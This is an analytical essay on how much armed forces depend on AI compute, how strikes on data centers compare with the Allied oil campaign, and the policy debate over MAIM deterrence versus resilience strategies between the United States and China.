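An intelligence unit that uses an AI model to search images needs chips running while it searches. If a strike shuts down the data center and no other capacity is available, the unit loses the model immediately. Inference therefore resembles fuel, but a shortage would come even faster because there is no reserve. Recovery could also be faster if other chips took over.

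A country would have to lose a great deal of its compute before its forces ran short. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, destroying 90 percent of American compute would leave roughly a million H100-equivalents, about as much as Colossus 2 contains. A 90 percent loss would leave China with 120,000 to 160,000, or one and a half to two times the capacity of the Horinger campus. A government could give its forces first claim on the remaining chips, but it is unclear how many they would need. Forces that keep secret data on separate, specially secured systems might also struggle to move their work to a commercial data center.

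Training is more like factory output. Forces that lose a training center keep the models they already have, as long as a copy survives with enough chips to run it. The loss matters only once the next model would have entered service. That is usually at least months away, because the developer has to finish training the model and the forces have to test it and fit it into their systems.

AI's help with weapons design takes the longest to affect a rival's forces. The political scientist James Fearon writes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even if an AI had brilliant ideas for drone swarms, for example, someone would have to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces would then face thousands of decisions about how to use the swarms. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path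 to Superintelligence*, also expects many benefits of advanced AI to take years, because people must validate discoveries and manufacture products.

Suppose a weapon is due to reach the forces in five years and a strike delays it by one. The forces would lack the weapon only during the sixth year, so the strike would not affect a war that ended in the fourth. The delay may also shrink before the weapon is due. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of a country's existing compute but new chips kept arriving at the current growth rate, its stock would be only a few days behind its former path after five years.

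Software weapons are an exception. A model that finds ways into enemy networks needs no factory, so its owner could use it soon after training ended.

| Use of compute | When the forces would feel the loss | Wartime counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for daily military work | At once, unless other chips take over | Fuel |
| Training the next model | When that model would have entered service, months or more later | Output of an aircraft plant |
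| Designing new weapons | When the weapons would have reached the forces, usually years later | Output of a plant not yet built |

### How much armed forces depend on compute today

Most of the public evidence comes from American officials and advocates. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, Ma (2026) reports that AI platforms from the software company Palantir helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the opening days of the Iran war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described his alarm, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over its terms of use, at what would happen if the software went down or a safeguard blocked a request in the middle of the next fight. Losing a supplier in this way would have the same immediate effect as losing a data center.

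David Deptula, a retired general who heads an air power institute, warns that a shortage of storage and computing "could be catastrophic". He argues that victory will go to the side that senses, decides and acts faster. Deptula was arguing for more data centers amid growing public opposition to them. His warning covers all kinds of military data, much of which ordinary servers can handle without AI chips.

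These statements show that American forces use AI in combat, but not how badly they would fight without it. Officers can still choose targets without AI, only more slowly, whereas a tank can't move without fuel. The slowdown matters only if officers can't choose targets as fast as their forces can strike them. An air force that can carry out 300 strikes a day, for example, loses little when its staff can identify only 400 targets a day instead of 1,000. Some military AI also works without a data center. Deptula points to Ukraine's increasingly autonomous drones as a sign of how wars will be fought, but a drone that steers itself with an onboard chip would keep flying even if every data center in the country were destroyed.

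Outsiders know less about China. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a rapid push to build AI into the Chinese armed forces. A related CSET study examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the military wanted to buy, which is weak evidence of what its units now depend on. If armed forces keep shifting work to large models, the comparison between inference and fuel will become more accurate.

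### Weapons that work without data centers

Nuclear forces have little need for large data centers. A missile on a submarine already has its warhead, propellant and guidance computer, and its crew receives orders over dedicated military networks. The nuclear powers built such forces decades before large AI models existed. A rival that lost all its AI compute could therefore still retaliate. Fearon adds that even a cyberattack on the nuclear command network would disable it only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored control.

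Fearon's broader argument weakens the case for attacking war potential at all. Before nuclear weapons, a state's security depended on the size of its forces, and therefore on its population and economy. Germany in 1944 could not keep invaders out without factories and fuel. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares the old kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Losing data centers would not stop a government from accepting that risk, and it might accept more if it feared for its survival.

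Many conventional weapons also work without remote computing, so a country that had lost its own compute could still attack its enemy's. Iran, for example, was not a leading AI power when its drones hit Amazon's data centers.

### Conditions behind the oil campaign

The bombing of the synthetic fuel plants weakened German forces already in the field. The Allies had air superiority, attacked the plants repeatedly and had good knowledge of repairs, while their armies were advancing on Germany. An attacker would struggle to reproduce most of these conditions against a nuclear-armed rival.

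By May 1944 the German fighter force could no longer keep American bombers away from the plants. Neither the United States nor China could expect its bombers to fly that freely over the other's territory. Mazarr argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Ukraine has damaged refineries across Russia without controlling the air, but Ukraine borders Russia, while an ocean separates the United States from China. Mazarr's figure of "hundreds" seems reasonable for a strike meant to destroy most of a country's compute, because installed chips are spread widely.

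The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, and a campaign against compute would also have to continue as new chips arrived. Against a nuclear power, every further attack is another chance for the war to escalate. If each attack has a chance q of leading to nuclear use, the chance that at least one of n attacks does so is:

**R = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

| Risk from each attack | 1 attack | 5 attacks | 22 attacks |
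|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 68% |

The risks in the first column are invented, and real attacks would not be independent of each other. A rival that had put up with ten attacks might put up with an eleventh or lose patience. But a government willing to take a small risk once might well refuse to take it 22 times.

Allied photo interpreters could usually tell when a fuel plant was about to restart, but satellite images give only a rough idea of a data center's computing power, and the owner can move surviving chips elsewhere. An attacker trying to hold back a rival's AI would also need to track the rival's software progress, which photographs don't show.

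The Allies were already at war when they bombed oil plants, so they did not risk starting one. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were likewise at war when they attacked data centers. But a peacetime strike on Chinese or American data centers could start a war between nuclear powers. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it or force concessions. Such a war is probably the most plausible setting for a sustained campaign against compute.

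Fuel shortages ruined German divisions because Allied and Soviet armies were there to exploit them. Fearon argues that even a state with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Without an invasion, the rival would have time to repair the damage to its compute. An attacker might still exploit a few days of lost computing in a naval or air battle near Taiwan.

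### Disarming, delaying and coercing

An attacker could target compute to disarm a rival, delay it or coerce it. Disarming a rival means taking away its forces' ability to fight. The oil campaign came close to this in some places by grounding aircraft and leaving tanks without gasoline. A strike on compute could do something similar to units that depended heavily on inference, but it would leave the rival's nuclear weapons ready to use.

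Most of the wartime evidence is about delay. Bombing delayed the growth of German aircraft production by some months, although the German air force was already losing for lack of pilots. The strikes on compute considered so far would likewise aim to postpone better models and new weapons.

Bombing did not persuade the German leadership to give up, so the wartime record offers little support for trying to coerce a rival by destroying its industry. But the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, which offered German leaders almost nothing in return for yielding. A demand to stop one AI project would be much easier to accept. The bombing also came after the war had started, so it cannot show whether a peacetime threat would have changed Germany's behavior.

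### The case for MAIM

MAIM relies on coercion to discourage states from seeking dominance, and on delay if one tries anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, so rivals would act before its project succeeded.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would also have the means to disrupt a rival's AI projects. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI.

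The argument depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might let one state undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts this because a disarming strike on a rival's submarines, mobile missiles and bombers would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse in realistic conditions. If an attack required 1,000 independent steps to work, and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, it would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Backup systems could improve those odds, but the attacker would still struggle to check its estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. They still list preventive war among the dangers of racing, since a state that believed the winner would dominate would have a motive to attack, even if it was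 wrong.

### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized MAIM in a 2025 RAND essay. Mazarr later summarized their argument: intelligence on a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and one might strike because it had misread the evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND critics as also doubting that even a credible threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its AI project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged.

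A simple calculation shows when this last objection holds. Let V be the value of winning the race and B the value of the slower program that rivals would tolerate. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and c the extra damage it would do beyond ending the project. Racing is worth (1 − s)V − sc on average, so the threat deters only if this is less than B:

**s > (V − B) / (V + c)**

Suppose the rival has to give up AI entirely to avoid sabotage (B is zero), and sabotage does it no harm beyond the loss of the project (c is zero). The threat could not work, because the chance of sabotage would have to exceed 100 percent. If the rival may instead keep a program worth 60 percent as much as winning, any chance of sabotage above 40 percent is enough for the threat to work.

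Hendrycks and Khoja's reply in effect makes B larger. They would limit the threat to especially risky methods, above all fully autonomous AI research, so that a rival could keep the rest of its program. If the rival raced anyway, it would have to divert resources to protecting its data centers, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that much of the danger critics blame on MAIM comes from the race and would exist without any deterrence policy.

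This reply is fairly strong only if states can distinguish forbidden research from permitted research. AI models already choose some experiments more efficiently than human experts do, so AI-assisted research could become autonomous gradually, with no clear dividing line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a similar assumption behind an earlier proposal to enforce a treaty with airstrikes on rogue data centers, namely that states could detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone built smarter-than-human AI.

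Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. They note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never defined exactly which attacks would bring retaliation. The example supports MAIM only weakly, because we don't know how many states wanted to attack the grid. Shutting down a grid is also a single, conspicuous act, whereas AI research advances gradually.

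Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim would almost certainly be able to retaliate, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Sabotage might also fail, because a developer can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. Threats of retaliation could also deter sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was more dangerous than falling behind.

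Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is about preemption, not retaliation. A state would sabotage a project because it considered the project an imminent threat, so it would not need to survive a first strike or know who had attacked it. That answers part of the comparison with nuclear weapons, but it makes the physical effect of sabotage more important, because preemptive sabotage has to stop the project, whereas a state can deter a nuclear attack with weapons it never fires. The bombing of Germany showed how hard it is to keep an industry shut down.

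Secret attacks would avoid some of the risk of retaliation, but Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may do less damage. Crippling the large American AI industry by physical force would take much more than a few small strikes, and the US nuclear arsenal may do much to deter an attack on that scale. He adds that China might prefer to copy American advances and put them to better use, in which case spying would be more useful to it than sabotage.

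In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider a preventive war over human-level AI unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent another state's. This nearly reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader.

### Delaney's estimate

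Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three steps and estimates a probability for each:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes.
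- If both of these hold, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that these threats and attacks slow AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, however, the first two steps alone produce that delay, and their combined probability is 42 percent. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that sabotage causes the delay and the United States then accepts limits on its AI.

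The result is sensitive to small changes in judgment. Raising each probability by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent but acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a violent American response. Six months is also hard to achieve with strikes on data centers alone, since new chips would soon close most of the gap.

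### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a policy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its AI infrastructure and the rest of society harder to disrupt, partly by dispersing, hiding and duplicating important facilities. Mazarr thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, which in his view stayed peaceful because neither side could expect to strike first and escape retaliation.

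*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach for the United States. The country would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

The choice between MAIM and resilience depends largely on how suddenly AI would shift the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country that automated AI research could leap far ahead within months or a few years. They fear that a secret, heavily protected project would then panic its rivals. Mueller likewise argues that a state cannot both protect its data centers as fully as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rivals.

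The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS recommends this kind of diplomacy, but it also wants the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing human-level AI. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, describes the CNAS report as suggesting military strikes. That goes well beyond recommending an exercise, and a Chinese official who saw only the summary could easily misjudge American intentions.
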